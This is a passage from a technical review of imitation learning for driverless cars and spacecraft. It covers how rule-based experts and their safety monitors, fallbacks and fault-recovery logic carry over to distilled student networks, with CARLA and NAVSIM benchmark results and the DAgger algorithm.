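Here v₀ is the speed the car would choose on an empty road, Δv is the closing speed, and a and b are the limits on acceleration and braking. The desired gap s* is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car travels in time T at its current speed, and a term that depends on the closing speed. With PDM-Lite's settings, a car approaching a red light at 10 m/s has a desired gap of about 12.3 metres. Once the real gap is that small, the car can no longer speed up, and it brakes harder as the gap shrinks.

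Stage 5 is a monitor. When it forecasts an overlap (the guard), it sets the target speed to zero (the fallback). PDM-Lite repeats this check at each time step, so the car can set off again as soon as the forecast is clear. PDM-Lite has no latch to keep the car stopped after that, so experiments on its students can't show whether a latch would survive copying.

Most of these stages depend on privileged information. CARLA supplies the exact position and speed of other road users, and the steering, throttle and brake settings of other vehicles. PDM-Lite can therefore brake for a car still hidden behind a building. It also has advance access to the locations of some accidents and roadworks that the simulator will place, and shifts its path sideways at those points. According to *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), PDM-Lite also identifies the type of situation and applies rules written for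 it.

PDM-Lite reads the simulator directly, so it has no sensors and no monitor for sensor faults. Experiments with it concern hazards on the road and provide little evidence about faults like the delivery robot's bad range readings.

### Experts and students on three benchmarks

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) compared PDM-Lite and their modified version of it, also called LEAD, with students from the TransFuser family, the older TFv5 and the newer TFv6. The students they trained combine camera images with laser scans, and in some versions radar, to output a path and a target speed, which ordinary controllers then follow.

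The main measure is the *driving score*, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The *Supplementary Material for LEAD* lists the penalties: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for ignoring a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The stricter *success rate* counts only routes completed with no infraction other than driving too slowly.

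Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres each. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres.

| Driver | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate | Longest6 v2 driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite (expert) | 97.0 | 92.3% | 73 |
| LEAD (expert) | 96.8 | 96.6% | 73 |
| TFv5 (student) | 83.5 | 67.3% | 23 |
| Best TFv6 (student) | 95.2 | 86.8% | 62 |

TFv6 failed on 13.2% of Bench2Drive routes, nearly four times the 3.4% failure rate of its teacher, LEAD. Its driving score is still almost as high as LEAD's, largely because the benchmark deducts few points for an infraction near the end of a short route.

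The gap is far larger in Town13, a CARLA town that the researchers withheld from training. Its 20 routes average 12.4 kilometres, and each contains roughly 100 hazards or other test situations. Penalties multiply over such distances, so Nguyen and colleagues also report a normalised score that adjusts the penalties for distance driven.

| Driver | Driving score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 36.3 | 58.5 |
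| TFv5, town withheld | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| TFv6, town withheld | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| TFv6, trained on all towns | 5.3 | 14.7 |

Unfamiliar streets account for part of the gap, since TFv6 did better after training in the same town. Even then, its score was only a quarter of PDM-Lite's. The comparison is slightly indirect because TFv6 learned from LEAD, and PDM-Lite is the only expert in the Town13 results.

Neither score measures the monitor separately. On a long route, a driver can score higher by stopping early, because the next collision would lower the score more than the remaining distance could raise it. A student that froze halfway might then outscore one that kept driving and met more hazards.

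### Limiting the teacher to what the student can see

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that PDM-Lite drove well but was a poor teacher. When it brakes for a hidden car, the student gets an example of braking with no visible cause. PDM-Lite also drives with small safety margins because it has access to every road user's exact speed. A student that copies those margins has to estimate the speeds from sensor data, so it is less certain of them.

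They therefore changed the expert in two ways. They removed information that the student lacks, such as pedestrians behind the car and traffic lights outside the camera's view. They also made the expert more cautious:

- It stops for a moving pedestrian once enough of the person is visible to the camera, instead of waiting for a forecast collision.
- When it turns across oncoming traffic, it doubles the length, width and height of the other vehicles' outlines in its collision check.
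- It makes a full stop when it detects an emergency vehicle and resumes only when the hazard has cleared.
- It slows down in rain, fog and darkness, and where parked cars or buildings block the view.

The changes for visibility lower its target speed by at most 1.75 m/s in total, so it still reaches 23.7 km/h on a street with a limit of 30 km/h.

The new pedestrian rule shows why this could help. PDM-Lite's guard is a forecast that depends on exact positions and speeds. LEAD's guard depends on how much of a moving person is visible to the camera, which is much closer to something the student can compute.

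To test the effect, Nguyen and colleagues trained the same student, TFv5, on similar amounts of data from each expert. Switching experts raised the student's driving score on Longest6 v2 from 22.5 to 34.1, averaged over three training runs, while both experts scored 73. On Bench2Drive's shorter routes, the student's score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

This is good evidence that a teacher's privileged information hurts its students' performance, and that students can improve without a better-performing teacher. But the experiment changed the expert's information and its caution together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The change also closed less than a quarter of the 50-point gap between student and expert on Longest6 v2.

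Giving the student more information also helped. With one version of TFv6, adding laser scans and radar to the cameras raised the Longest6 v2 score from 43 to 54. Radar measures how fast other vehicles are approaching. PDM-Lite always had this information, but it can only be estimated from camera images.

Limiting the teacher had another benefit for recovery. A less informed teacher makes some of the mistakes its student will make and demonstrates how to recover from them. On the project page for *LEAD*, Nguyen and colleagues show the new expert pulling into an unsafe gap, because it now lacks information about oncoming traffic, and then getting out. PDM-Lite would have avoided the gap, so its students would not have seen how to get out of it.

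### Which infractions fell

The figures below, from an earlier draft by Nguyen and colleagues, are infractions per kilometre driven on Longest6 v2, broken down by type. The TFv6 column shows a version with the same sensors as TFv5, so it is weaker than the best TFv6 above.

| Infraction | TFv5 taught by PDM-Lite | TFv5 taught by LEAD | TFv6 taught by LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a vehicle | 1.37 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
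| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Running a red light | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Leaving the lane | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Straying from the route | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Getting stuck | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Changing the teacher halved TFv5's collisions with vehicles and cut its red-light violations by about 90%. PDM-Lite's braking rules are meant to prevent both, so the student seems to have copied those rules better. Average route completion fell from 71% to 63%, though it varied widely between training runs, so the higher score came from safer driving.

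The counts still don't measure missed detections. They don't include how many hazards the student met, or whether it failed to notice a hazard, noticed it too late or braked too weakly.

The improvement at red lights may come partly from where the car waits. Some of CARLA's traffic lights hang high above the road, and the old expert sometimes stopped so close that the light was hard to see. A student stopped there would need some memory that the light was red. LEAD stops farther back, where the light stays in view, so the student doesn't need that memory.

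In CARLA's standard data, most stops at red lights happen behind other cars, so a student can learn to stop for the queue instead of the light, even when the light is visible. For a larger training set, Nguyen and colleagues removed the cars in front and lengthened the red phase. They also created junctions where faulty lights show green in every direction while traffic keeps crossing, so the student has to wait for a gap. These junctions are the closest thing in their data to a sensor fault, because a signal that the student normally relies on is wrong.

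#### A recovery that came from a shortcut

TFv6 strays from the route three times as often as TFv5, even though it commits fewer of most other infractions. TFv5 receives a single target point and tends to steer straight for it. This causes crashes when a parked vehicle is in the way, but it also brings the car back after it has left the route. TFv6 receives three target points and processes them together with the rest of the scene, which weakens this tendency, so it hits fewer obstacles but is worse at returning to the route.

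TFv5's recovery came from a shortcut that happened to help when the car was lost, rather than from imitating the expert. A change that made the student safer in traffic removed much of this recovery. Engineers who improve a student therefore need to retest its recoveries, including unintended ones.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap between TFv6 and its expert to the limits of behaviour cloning, especially compounding errors and the inability to recover after leaving the route. They suggest DAgger or *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and error). Their explanation fits the long routes well but Bench2Drive less well, because a Bench2Drive route takes only about 15 seconds at 10 m/s, which leaves little time for errors to build up. Many failures there may be first mistakes, such as braking too late for a hazard. According to the project page, TFv6 succeeded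 on 91.7% of the emergency-braking routes but only 40% of those that required giving way, where TFv5 also scored 40%. Without the expert's results for each skill, it is unclear how much of this weakness comes from copying.

Part of TFv6's improvement came from adjusting the hand-written controller that follows the student's path. In the supplement's step-by-step comparison, this raised the Longest6 v2 score from 50.0 to 57.7. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings on a route in Town06, one of the benchmark's six towns, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

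### Getting moving again after a stop

A driving policy also has to leave its fallback. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes the inertia problem, in which a student learns the shortcut that a stopped car stays stopped. Such a student stops at a light or behind a queue and then fails to set off again.

TransFuser deals with this by adding two hand-written rules outside the network. If the car has stood still for longer than a red light should last, a creep rule moves it slowly forward. An obstacle check cancels the creep if the laser scanner registers something just in front of the car. Together they form a small recovery system in which the creep rule's timer detects the problem and the obstacle check stops the recovery from causing a collision.

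A creep rule is safe only if a long stop is always a mistake. On the delivery robot, the rule would override the latch and drive the robot away when only an operator should end the stop. An engineer who adds such a rule to a student has to give the rule the reason for the stop as well as its length.

The *LEAD* paper doesn't discuss the inertia problem or say whether TFv6 still uses a creep rule. CARLA records a car as stuck after 180 seconds without action, and this happened 0.24 times per kilometre with TFv5 and 0.01 times with TFv6. But a car can also get stuck because it has driven into something, which TFv6 does less often, so the lower count alone doesn't show that the network has learned to restart.

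Some drivers trained by reinforcement learning get direct practice at getting unstuck. In PlanRL, a training run ends if the car moves at less than 0.1 m/s for over 90 seconds. Training then shifts the driver towards accelerating in the situations it met during the last 100 steps. After a collision or traffic violation, it shifts the driver towards slowing down instead. Behaviour cloning has no equivalent, because recordings of a competent expert contain few cases of being stuck for no reason.

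Lim and colleagues report that DriveAdapter, an earlier system, added hand-written emergency-braking rules to a driver trained by reinforcement learning, which significantly improved the driver's performance.

### Copying the check as well as the action

The expert's collision check influences the TransFuser students only through the actions they copy. In *Hydra-MDP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a student to predict the results of its teacher's checks. That teacher is the rule-based scoring system of PDM-Closed, the planner on which Sima and colleagues modelled PDM-Lite.

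The student chooses from a fixed list of up to 8,192 four-second paths, which summarise 700,000 recorded ones. Before training, a program simulates every path in every recorded scene using the true positions of other road users. It scores each path separately on avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time to collision, comfort and progress. The student learns to predict each score through a separate output, using camera images and laser scans. It also learns to predict how closely each path matches the human driver's.

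This largely solves the problem that dangerous examples are rare for the check. A human driver may go for months without a near miss, but in almost any street some of the 8,192 paths lead into a parked car or off the road. Ordinary recordings therefore contain examples of danger for the student to learn from.

In operation, the student picks the path with the lowest cost:

−[w₁ log S_human + w₂ log S_collision + w₃ log S_road + w₄ log(5S_time + 2S_comfort + 5S_progress)]

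Each S is a predicted score, with higher values for better paths, and the weights w set how much each score counts. Suppose w₁ is 0.05 and w₂ is 0.5. Path A scores 0.5 for resembling the human driver but only 0.05 for avoiding a collision. Path B scores 0.05 and 0.95 on the same two measures. If the other scores are equal, these two terms add 1.53 to the cost of A and 0.18 to the cost of B, so the student takes the safer path even though it is less like the human's.

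The table shows results on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic. All the students choose from the full list of paths, and higher scores are better in every column.

| What the student learns | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving only | 97.2 | 89.1 | 80.9 |
| Human driving and one combined safety score | 97.5 | 88.9 | 80.2 |
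| Human driving and separate scores | 97.9 | 91.7 | 83.0 |
| The same, with adjusted weights | 98.1 | 96.1 | 85.7 |
| The same, with progress as a further score | 98.3 | 96.0 | 86.5 |

Separate outputs worked better than a single combined score, which did slightly worse overall than copying the human alone. Adjusting the weights changed only how the student chose among its predictions, but it cut the shortfall in staying on the road from 8.3 points to 3.9. So the student could already recognise many of the bad paths, but its predictions had too little influence on its choice. An engineer can find and fix this fault only if the check has a separate output.

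Li, Wang and colleagues also tried a hand-written check that used object positions estimated by a perception network. With a shorter list of 4,096 paths, this check raised the overall score only from 79.7 to 79.9, while the learned scores raised it to 82.6. An explicit monitor's performance depends on the accuracy of its inputs, and PDM-Lite's monitor performs well partly because the simulator gives it perfect inputs.

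*Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) added more rules to the teacher, including obeying traffic lights, driving in the right direction and keeping to the lane. In the smaller of two versions, the driving-direction score rose from 97.5 to 98.9 and the lane-keeping score from 65.5 to 67.2. The benchmark can't show whether copying the traffic-light check helped, because the student already scored 99.9 without it, as did a TransFuser student that had only copied driving.

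Neither paper tested its student in a full closed loop or with injected faults. NAVSIM takes one plan from the student and simulates it for four seconds, while other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so the student never has to respond to the results of its own mistakes. NAVSIM v2 is closer to a closed-loop test because it adds scenes that start from a shifted position or a different speed. On the difficult test set of NAVSIM v2, a camera-only model related to TFv6 scored 31.4, compared with 51.3 for a planner with privileged information.

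Hydra-MDP's predicted scores could also serve as an alarm. An engineer could program the car to stop whenever even the best path has a low score for avoiding collisions, which would turn the ranking into a monitor with a guard and a fallback. But the scores come from the same network and sensors as the plan, so if a dirty lens hides a pedestrian, the student may choose a path through the pedestrian and also score that path as safe.

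## Fault protection in working spacecraft and driverless cars

When a control unit fails on a satellite, nobody can inspect it in person, and the satellite may be out of radio contact. Its fault protection has to handle the problem alone or keep the satellite safe until its operators can help. Much of this work is cutting power to units and starting spares, so a student that copies only the steering commands gets no examples of these actions.

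### Five levels of protection

Chanthery, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures*, describe how satellites divide FDIR into levels:

| Level | Fault | Response | Mode afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A unit detects a fault that it can fix | The unit reconfigures itself | As before |
| 1 | A unit detects a fault that it can't fix | The on-board computer reconfigures it, usually by using spare hardware | As before |
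| 2 | The sensors for attitude and orbit disagree | The satellite protects itself without knowing the cause | Safe mode |
| 3 | The on-board software fails and a watchdog raises the alarm | The software restarts, sometimes on a spare computer | Safe mode |
| 4 | A major external alarm, such as a very low battery or too fast a spin | The satellite protects itself | Safe mode |

A *watchdog* is a timer that working software keeps resetting. If the software hangs, the timer runs out and triggers a restart. *Safe mode* is a fallback for the whole satellite, designed to give operators as much time as possible to find and fix the problem.

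Faults at levels 0 and 1 are easy to diagnose because they show up in the failed unit. At higher levels the cause is usually unknown, and operators on the ground may have to improvise a search for it, switching off one piece of equipment at a time. According to Chanthery and colleagues, the satellite is often unavailable for several hours to several days.

Chanthery and colleagues' test case shows why such a search can be necessary. Up to six instruments send data through a shared network to a memory unit, and the on-board computer checks each instrument's health once a second. If one instrument starts sending enormous packets, it can clog the network and stop the healthy instruments from responding either. Watching the network for longer doesn't reveal which instrument is at fault, so the computer has to switch off the instruments' network ports one by one until the others respond again.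 The researchers generated this procedure automatically and ran it successfully on a physical test bench.

The search is hard to copy because each action is partly an experiment. A student would have to remember which ports it had already tried and connect each result to the port it had just switched off.

### From a bad reading to a recovery action

European satellites follow a common standard for linking a fault to its response, which Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2024) describe in *Convolutional Neural Network Design and Evaluation for Real-Time Multivariate Time Series Fault*. The link has four parts:

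1. A parameter monitor compares one signal with fixed limits or an expected value, or checks how fast it is changing.
2. A functional monitor combines one or more of these checks. It fires only if they fail for a set number of consecutive samples.
3. The functional monitor raises a numbered event, which usually stands for the cause of the fault.
4. A table links the event to a recovery action, which a stored procedure then carries out.

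The delivery robot's rule of three bad readings in a row is a simple version of the second part. Requiring more readings in a row reduces false alarms but slows the response.

Operators can also adjust each part separately. If they know a sensor is broken, they can disable its monitor and leave the others running. A student that had learned the whole chain in its weights would have no single monitor to disable.

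### One fault on Eu:CROPIS

The satellite Eu:CROPIS has two control units that run its magnetic torquers, electromagnets that turn the satellite by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field. The FDIR software regularly receives the state of both units and two error signals, which summarise problems such as communication timeouts, invalid responses, too much current or too little voltage.

The example below follows the rules Bloem and colleagues wrote down for this software. Unit 1 has a non-critical error, such as a timeout, and then a severe one. Later the spare fails too.

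| Step | What the software receives | What it commands | May it still switch units afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unit 1 on, non-critical error | Unit 1 off | Yes |
| 2 | Both units off, no error | Unit 1 on | Yes |
| 3 | Unit 1 on, severe error | Unit 1 off | Yes |
| 4 | Both units off, no error | Unit 2 on | No |
| 5 | Unit 2 on, severe error | Safe mode | No |
| 6 | Reset command from the ground | Nothing | Yes |

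In steps 2 and 4 the software receives the same signals but gives different commands, so it has to store which unit ran last and why it turned that unit off. The response in step 5 also depends on earlier events. If unit 2 had a severe error after the reset in step 6, the software should switch to unit 1 instead of entering safe mode.

In Bloem and colleagues' specification, neither the permission to switch, which acts as a latch, nor the record of the last active unit corresponds to a real signal on the satellite. If an engineer recorded only the listed signals, the student would have to infer both from past events, which it might not manage. The first switch may have happened months before the second fault, and one month at one reading per second is 2.6 million readings.

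The logic has five binary inputs and two stored bits, which give only 128 combinations, so a network could represent these rules exactly, much as a tiny network can represent the delivery robot's monitor. But if engineers have to write out every combination to train and check the network, they gain little by replacing the original code.

#### Bugs that random tests missed

Bloem and colleagues also tested the satellite's actual software, which adds details such as repeating a power command that gets lost. They introduced small bugs one at a time, for example by deleting a line or swapping "and" for "or". Seventy-three of the resulting programs broke the specification.

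Random inputs exposed 46 of these programs within 100 steps and 69 within 10,000, but no more within 100,000. Tests derived from the specification exposed only 52, including three that the random tests had missed. To expose those three, a test had to cycle several times through a non-critical error, the unit turning off, and the unit turning on again before a severe error or a reset. The one remaining bug involved the timeout for a power command, which the specification didn't cover.

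An engineer testing a neural policy distilled from this software would face the same problem. Injecting random faults finds most errors with little effort, but some safeguards matter only after a particular sequence of events, which the engineer has to script.

### Why copied control commands leave most of this out

In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe a neural network that pointed the small satellite InnoCube in orbit. It learned by trial and error in simulation, so it isn't a distilled student, but its inputs and outputs are typical of a network that a student might replace or imitate. They have little in common with those of the Eu:CROPIS software:

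| | InnoCube's pointing network | Eu:CROPIS's FDIR software |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Errors in attitude, rotation and wheel speed; wheel speeds; magnetic field; last command | Which unit is on; error signals; reset from the ground |
| Outputs | Torques for three reaction wheels | Power to each unit; safe mode |
| Past information | Mostly one earlier reading, a second before | Last active unit; permission to switch |

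Reaction wheels are spinning wheels that turn a satellite when they speed up or slow down. The network outputs only three wheel torques, so it can't restart a control unit or start a spare. It also doesn't receive electrical current readings, communication timeouts or watchdog alarms, so it can't diagnose a fault that appears only in those signals.

A recording of the torques might still contain a faint sign of a restart. Suppose a unit restarts once a month and the wheels receive no commands for ten seconds. At one reading per second, those ten readings make up about 0.0004% of the month's data. Even if a student learned from them, it would learn only to stop commanding the wheels for a while, not to restart the unit.

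Some faults show up in the network's inputs. InnoCube's network receives its last command and the wheel speeds, so it could in principle detect a wheel that responds too weakly. A student might then copy a teacher that compensates by driving the weak wheel harder or relying more on other motion.

Engineers could also add error signals to a student's inputs and power commands to its outputs. This would remove the mismatch but leave the problems of rarity and memory. A watchdog for the student's own computer would still have to run outside the student.

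### Two learned controllers that have flown

Learned controllers are still rare in orbit. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 203 papers. Only three reported tests in orbit, and two of those described the same flight. Another 131 used simple or unspecified simulations, or fit no other category.

In one of the two flights, InnoCube's, the network pointed the satellite to within 1 degree on each axis in all seven repeated trials, according to Lu and colleagues, while the satellite's ordinary controller did so in three of seven. The comparison favours the network because Djebko's team had not tuned the ordinary controller for high performance.

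InnoCube's FDIR runs separately from the network, alongside a "Safety Cage" that compares the satellite's measurements with fixed limits. If the measurements look abnormal, the cage turns the network off and puts the satellite into a safe idle state. The pointing results don't measure how reliably this works.

The other flight used a similar arrangement. On 27 May 2025, in the APIARY experiment, a network took control of Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. The network had about seven minutes for eight manoeuvres (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025).

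During the first docking attempt, the robot's position error exceeded a limit. Software outside the network detected this and returned control to Astrobee's ordinary controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt, and the network docked the robot.

Chapin and colleagues couldn't determine the cause, but they suspect that the robot misjudged its position because of the station's movement. The network received the position error as an input, so here it had the warning sign. But it could output only forces and torques, so it could try to correct its position but couldn't hand control to another controller. A student of the complete system would need to be able to do both, and would also need a rule for when to try again, which a person decided on this flight.

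The docking failure is direct evidence that an external monitor and fallback can rescue a learned controller in space, but one event isn't enough to estimate how often they would succeed.

### A learned detector for stuck sensors

Searches of research preprints found no direct test of a network distilled from a complete FDIR chain. The closest evidence comes from networks that do one part of the chain's work, and it is only indirect evidence of what distillation would preserve.

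Gallon and colleagues worked on Astrone KI, a design for a drone-like spacecraft that would fly over asteroids. They wanted to detect *stuck* sensors, which keep reporting the same value, as the delivery robot's frozen range sensor does. A stuck value can lie within its normal limits, so a threshold monitor can miss it until the effects appear elsewhere in the spacecraft. By then the fault may require a more drastic recovery.

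A student that copied the threshold monitors perfectly would miss these faults too. Gallon and colleagues avoided this by training their network on the true times of simulated faults instead of on the monitors' alarms. They simulated flights over a flat asteroid surface and made an accelerometer and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures rotation, stick for 30 to 110 samples at a time. The sensors stuck at either their last value or a random one, with or without added noise.

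The network takes the last 180 samples from both sensors as input. Comparing the two sensors helps because a steady reading isn't always a fault. In straight flight, the IMU's signal can be flat while the accelerometer's signal still changes with the local gravity.

The network replaces only the first check in the chain. Its output, "fault" or "no fault", goes into the existing software as an ordinary monitored parameter, and only 27 fault reports in a row trigger the recovery action. The results on simulated flights were:

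| Measure | Accelerometer | IMU |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed completely | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Faults with an on-and-off detection | 10.8% | 7.0% |
| Recovery actions that had a real fault behind them (precision) | 99% | 99% |
| Faults that triggered a recovery (recall, with some faults left out) | 95% | 85% |

The last row probably makes the network look somewhat better than it was. Recovery required the network to detect a fault in 27 consecutive samples, but Gallon and colleagues left out of the calculation any fault that it noticed without reaching that count. The shortest faults lasted only 30 samples, so the network had to recognise them within about three. A real sensor that stuck permanently would give it more time.

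The 99% precision depends on how common faults are. In the simulations, a new fault began a few hundred samples after the last one ended, and there was about one false recovery for every 99 correct ones. If faults in flight were 1,000 times rarer but false alarms stayed just as frequent, there would be about one correct recovery for every ten false ones. Only about 9% of recovery actions would respond to a real fault.

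Gallon and colleagues chose settings that gave fewer false alarms but missed more faults, because an unnecessary recovery could interrupt the mission or even put the spacecraft into safe mode. They could accept the missed faults because the ordinary FDIR chain remained in place and would eventually detect the consequences. Without that chain, missing the same 13.8% of IMU faults would be much more serious.

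#### A detector that engineers can read

In a second paper, *Machine Learning-based vs Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2024) compared the network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the signal. The tree tested for the signs a human would look for: a sudden jump, a value far outside the normal range, or a signal that had stopped changing.

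Both detectors were right at least 97% of the time when they reported a fault. On the IMU, the tree had a recall of 75% and the network 96%. The tree's recall fell to 68% on the accelerometer, for which it was not retrained, while the network again reached 96%. All the faults the tree missed on the accelerometer had noise on top of the stuck value, which made the signal appear to keep changing.

Engineers can easily find and explain the tree's weakness. The network also had trouble with noisy faults, but engineers can't tell from its weights which ones it will miss. Gallon and colleagues think a readable detector is more likely to be used in flight for this reason, even though it detects fewer faults. They suggest using either detector with the traditional chain as a fallback.

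### Recovering from weak reaction wheels

Ibrahim, Taheri and colleagues (2026) went further and included a recovery in *Perron-Frobenius Contractive Operator Matching for Data-Driven Reachable Fault Identification and Recovery*. They simulated a satellite whose four reaction wheels can each lose some of their effect. Their method works in four steps:

1. Before the flight, learned models predict how the satellite's likely states will spread out over time under each fault in a small library.
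2. During the flight, the program searches for the fault strengths that best explain the measurements. These don't have to match any fault in the library.
3. It predicts where the satellite is heading with the fault and where it would be heading without it.
4. It calculates a correction that moves the first prediction towards the second, and adds this to the ordinary controller's command.

With measured values yₗ and predicted values h(xₗ(w)) for fault w, the second step minimises

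Σ ½ (h(xₗ(w)) − yₗ)ᵀ R⁻¹ (h(xₗ(w)) − yₗ),

where R describes the measurement noise, so the search gives less weight to noisier measurements.

In the main test, all four wheels were faulty at once, in a combination that the library didn't contain. The true fault coefficients were 0.15, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.25, and every estimate was accurate to within 0.002. The satellite's deviation from healthy flight combines errors in angle, rotation and wheel speed into one number. After ten seconds, it was 0.99 with the recovery and 10.58 without it, a reduction by a factor of 10.68.

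The estimates were also accurate on average across 25 other random faults. But the recovery figures come from a single fault in simulation, and the faults stayed constant throughout. The mathematical guarantee is too loose to be of much practical use, because it bounded the models' prediction error at about 226 when the measured error was about 3.

This recovery is still a control action. It suits a weakened wheel, but it can't restart a frozen control unit or bring a spare wheel into service. Of the FDIR responses discussed here, a student could most plausibly copy this kind of compensation, because the evidence is in the satellite's motion and the response is in its torque commands.

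Fault estimation could also remain separate from the student. Lu and colleagues distinguish between learned controllers that must infer a fault from the satellite's motion and those that receive an explicit estimate of it. *Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching* (2026) describes one way to produce such an estimate for a simulated satellite with four wheels. Engineers could feed the estimate to both the student and an explicit monitor. If the student then failed to respond to a fault, they could check whether the error was in the estimate or in the student.

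*Space AI* (2025) recommends a similar division of responsibility. On-board systems would quickly handle common, well-understood faults and pass ambiguous ones to ground operators. Learned recovery strategies would have clear limits on their authority and a safe fallback.

### What would count as evidence for driverless cars

A driverless car has to reach a safe state within seconds of a fault, so it can't wait days for its operators to find the problem. Stopping in the middle of a busy road may not be safe. The car's fallback therefore depends more on its surroundings than a satellite's safe mode does.

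The spacecraft results can't show which car companies distil their driving models or how well their safety layers work. Astrobee's change of controller was an observed rescue, but InnoCube's Safety Cage is a stated design, and a description of a design doesn't measure its effect. To measure a car's safety layer, a company would have to report how many dangerous plans and faults the layer faced, how many it caught, how often it intervened unnecessarily and how often the fallback ended safely.

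The effect of distillation also depends on the teacher. If a company distils a large driving network into a smaller one, the large network may have no explicit monitor for distillation to remove, but the smaller one could still lose rare abilities that the large one had learned. If the large network had a separate rule-based safety layer, that layer can stay in place around the smaller network, but engineers need to retest it because the smaller network may make different mistakes.

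#### What crash records can miss

Public crash records are a weak test of whether a safeguard has disappeared. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million kilometres and has 100 faults that require the fallback, one every 100,000 kilometres. Suppose also that the old system mishandles 1% of these faults, its distilled replacement mishandles 10%, and one mishandled fault in 20 leads to a crash. The expected number of crashes is then 0.05 with the old system and 0.5 with the replacement, which is too few to tell them apart reliably.

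| System | Faults mishandled | Expected crashes | Chance of no crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Distilled replacement | 10 | 0.5 | 61% |

The replacement's safeguard fails ten times as often, but its record would more likely than not contain no crash from this cause. The fleet would have to drive about 60 million kilometres to have a 95% chance of at least one such crash. Crashes from other causes would make the difference harder to see.

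A detailed crash report can show that a safeguard failed on one occasion, especially if it includes the car's internal data. It usually can't show how often the safeguard worked, because a fault that ends in a safe stop produces no crash to report. It also can't show whether distillation caused the failure unless someone knows how the earlier system would have responded. A company could find out by replaying the same faults in simulation with the old and new systems and comparing when each detects the fault, what it does next and when it starts driving again.

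## Retraining on the student's own mistakes: DAgger and its variants

A teacher that always brakes on time gives the student no examples of what to do after braking late. DAgger provides such examples by putting the student in control and recording what the teacher would have done in each situation the student reaches.

### The algorithm and its error bound

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger as a loop:

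1. Record the teacher and train a first student on the recordings.
2. Run the student. At each step, store its observation together with the action the teacher would have taken.
3. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new student on the whole set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the student that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the teacher can also act in the student's place at random steps. This keeps a poor student from filling the data with situations that a better one would never meet.

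If the delivery robot's first student keeps driving after the third bad reading, the teacher labels the fourth reading "brake", and the next student trains on that reading and its label.

DAgger also exposes shortcuts, such as learning to repeat the last command. Such a student's commands differ from those in ordinary recordings at only one reading per trip. But when the student drives through a one-minute simulated fault, its commands differ from the teacher's at almost 600 readings, and DAgger adds all of them to the next round's training data.

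Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the students satisfies

student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + u × T × ε + a constant.

Here T is the number of steps in a run, and ε is the lowest average error that any single student could achieve on the states collected over all rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes control immediately afterwards.

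The bound comes from comparing runs in which the student controls the first t steps and the teacher controls the rest. Giving the student one more step changes the cost only if it disagrees with the teacher at that step, and then by at most u. Extending the student's control from no steps to all T steps therefore adds at most u × T × ε.

Suppose the delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 for each reading at which it drives on when it should be braking. If the student misses the third bad reading and the teacher takes control at the fourth, the robot brakes one reading late, so u = 1. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the student's mistakes add at most 1 to the cost, apart from the constant, compared with at most 1,000 under the bound for behaviour cloning.

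But suppose an obstacle is 10.5 metres ahead at the third bad reading. A robot that brakes at once stops half a metre short, but one that brakes a reading later hits the obstacle. If a collision ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as 1,000 and the bound is no better than before. DAgger's advantage depends on whether the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes with little further loss.

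The bound also depends on ε being small. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the bound assumes a student can achieve low error on the states it visits, and that it doesn't guarantee good performance from limited data. Ross and colleagues give a version for limited data, but it requires on the order of u²T² rounds, which is a million for the delivery robot even when u = 1.

In practice far fewer rounds can be enough. In a racing game, Ross and colleagues collected one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds the student no longer fell off the track. A student trained only on the teacher's laps didn't improve with more of them, because most were alike.

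In the second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so cloned students often got stuck right in front of them. DAgger students got stuck too, but they then learned from the teacher's labels how to get free, which the teacher itself had never needed to do.

### Labels from a teacher with memory

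In DAgger, the teacher's label depends only on the current state. A teacher with a counter or a latch violates this condition unless the state includes the teacher's memory. The teacher therefore has to update its memory throughout the student's trajectory.

Suppose the delivery robot's student brakes at the fourth bad reading instead of the third, stops, and then sets off at the first good reading. Engineers could label this run by letting the teacher process every reading from the start, or by storing the readings and later giving them to the teacher one at a time, clearing its memory before each one.

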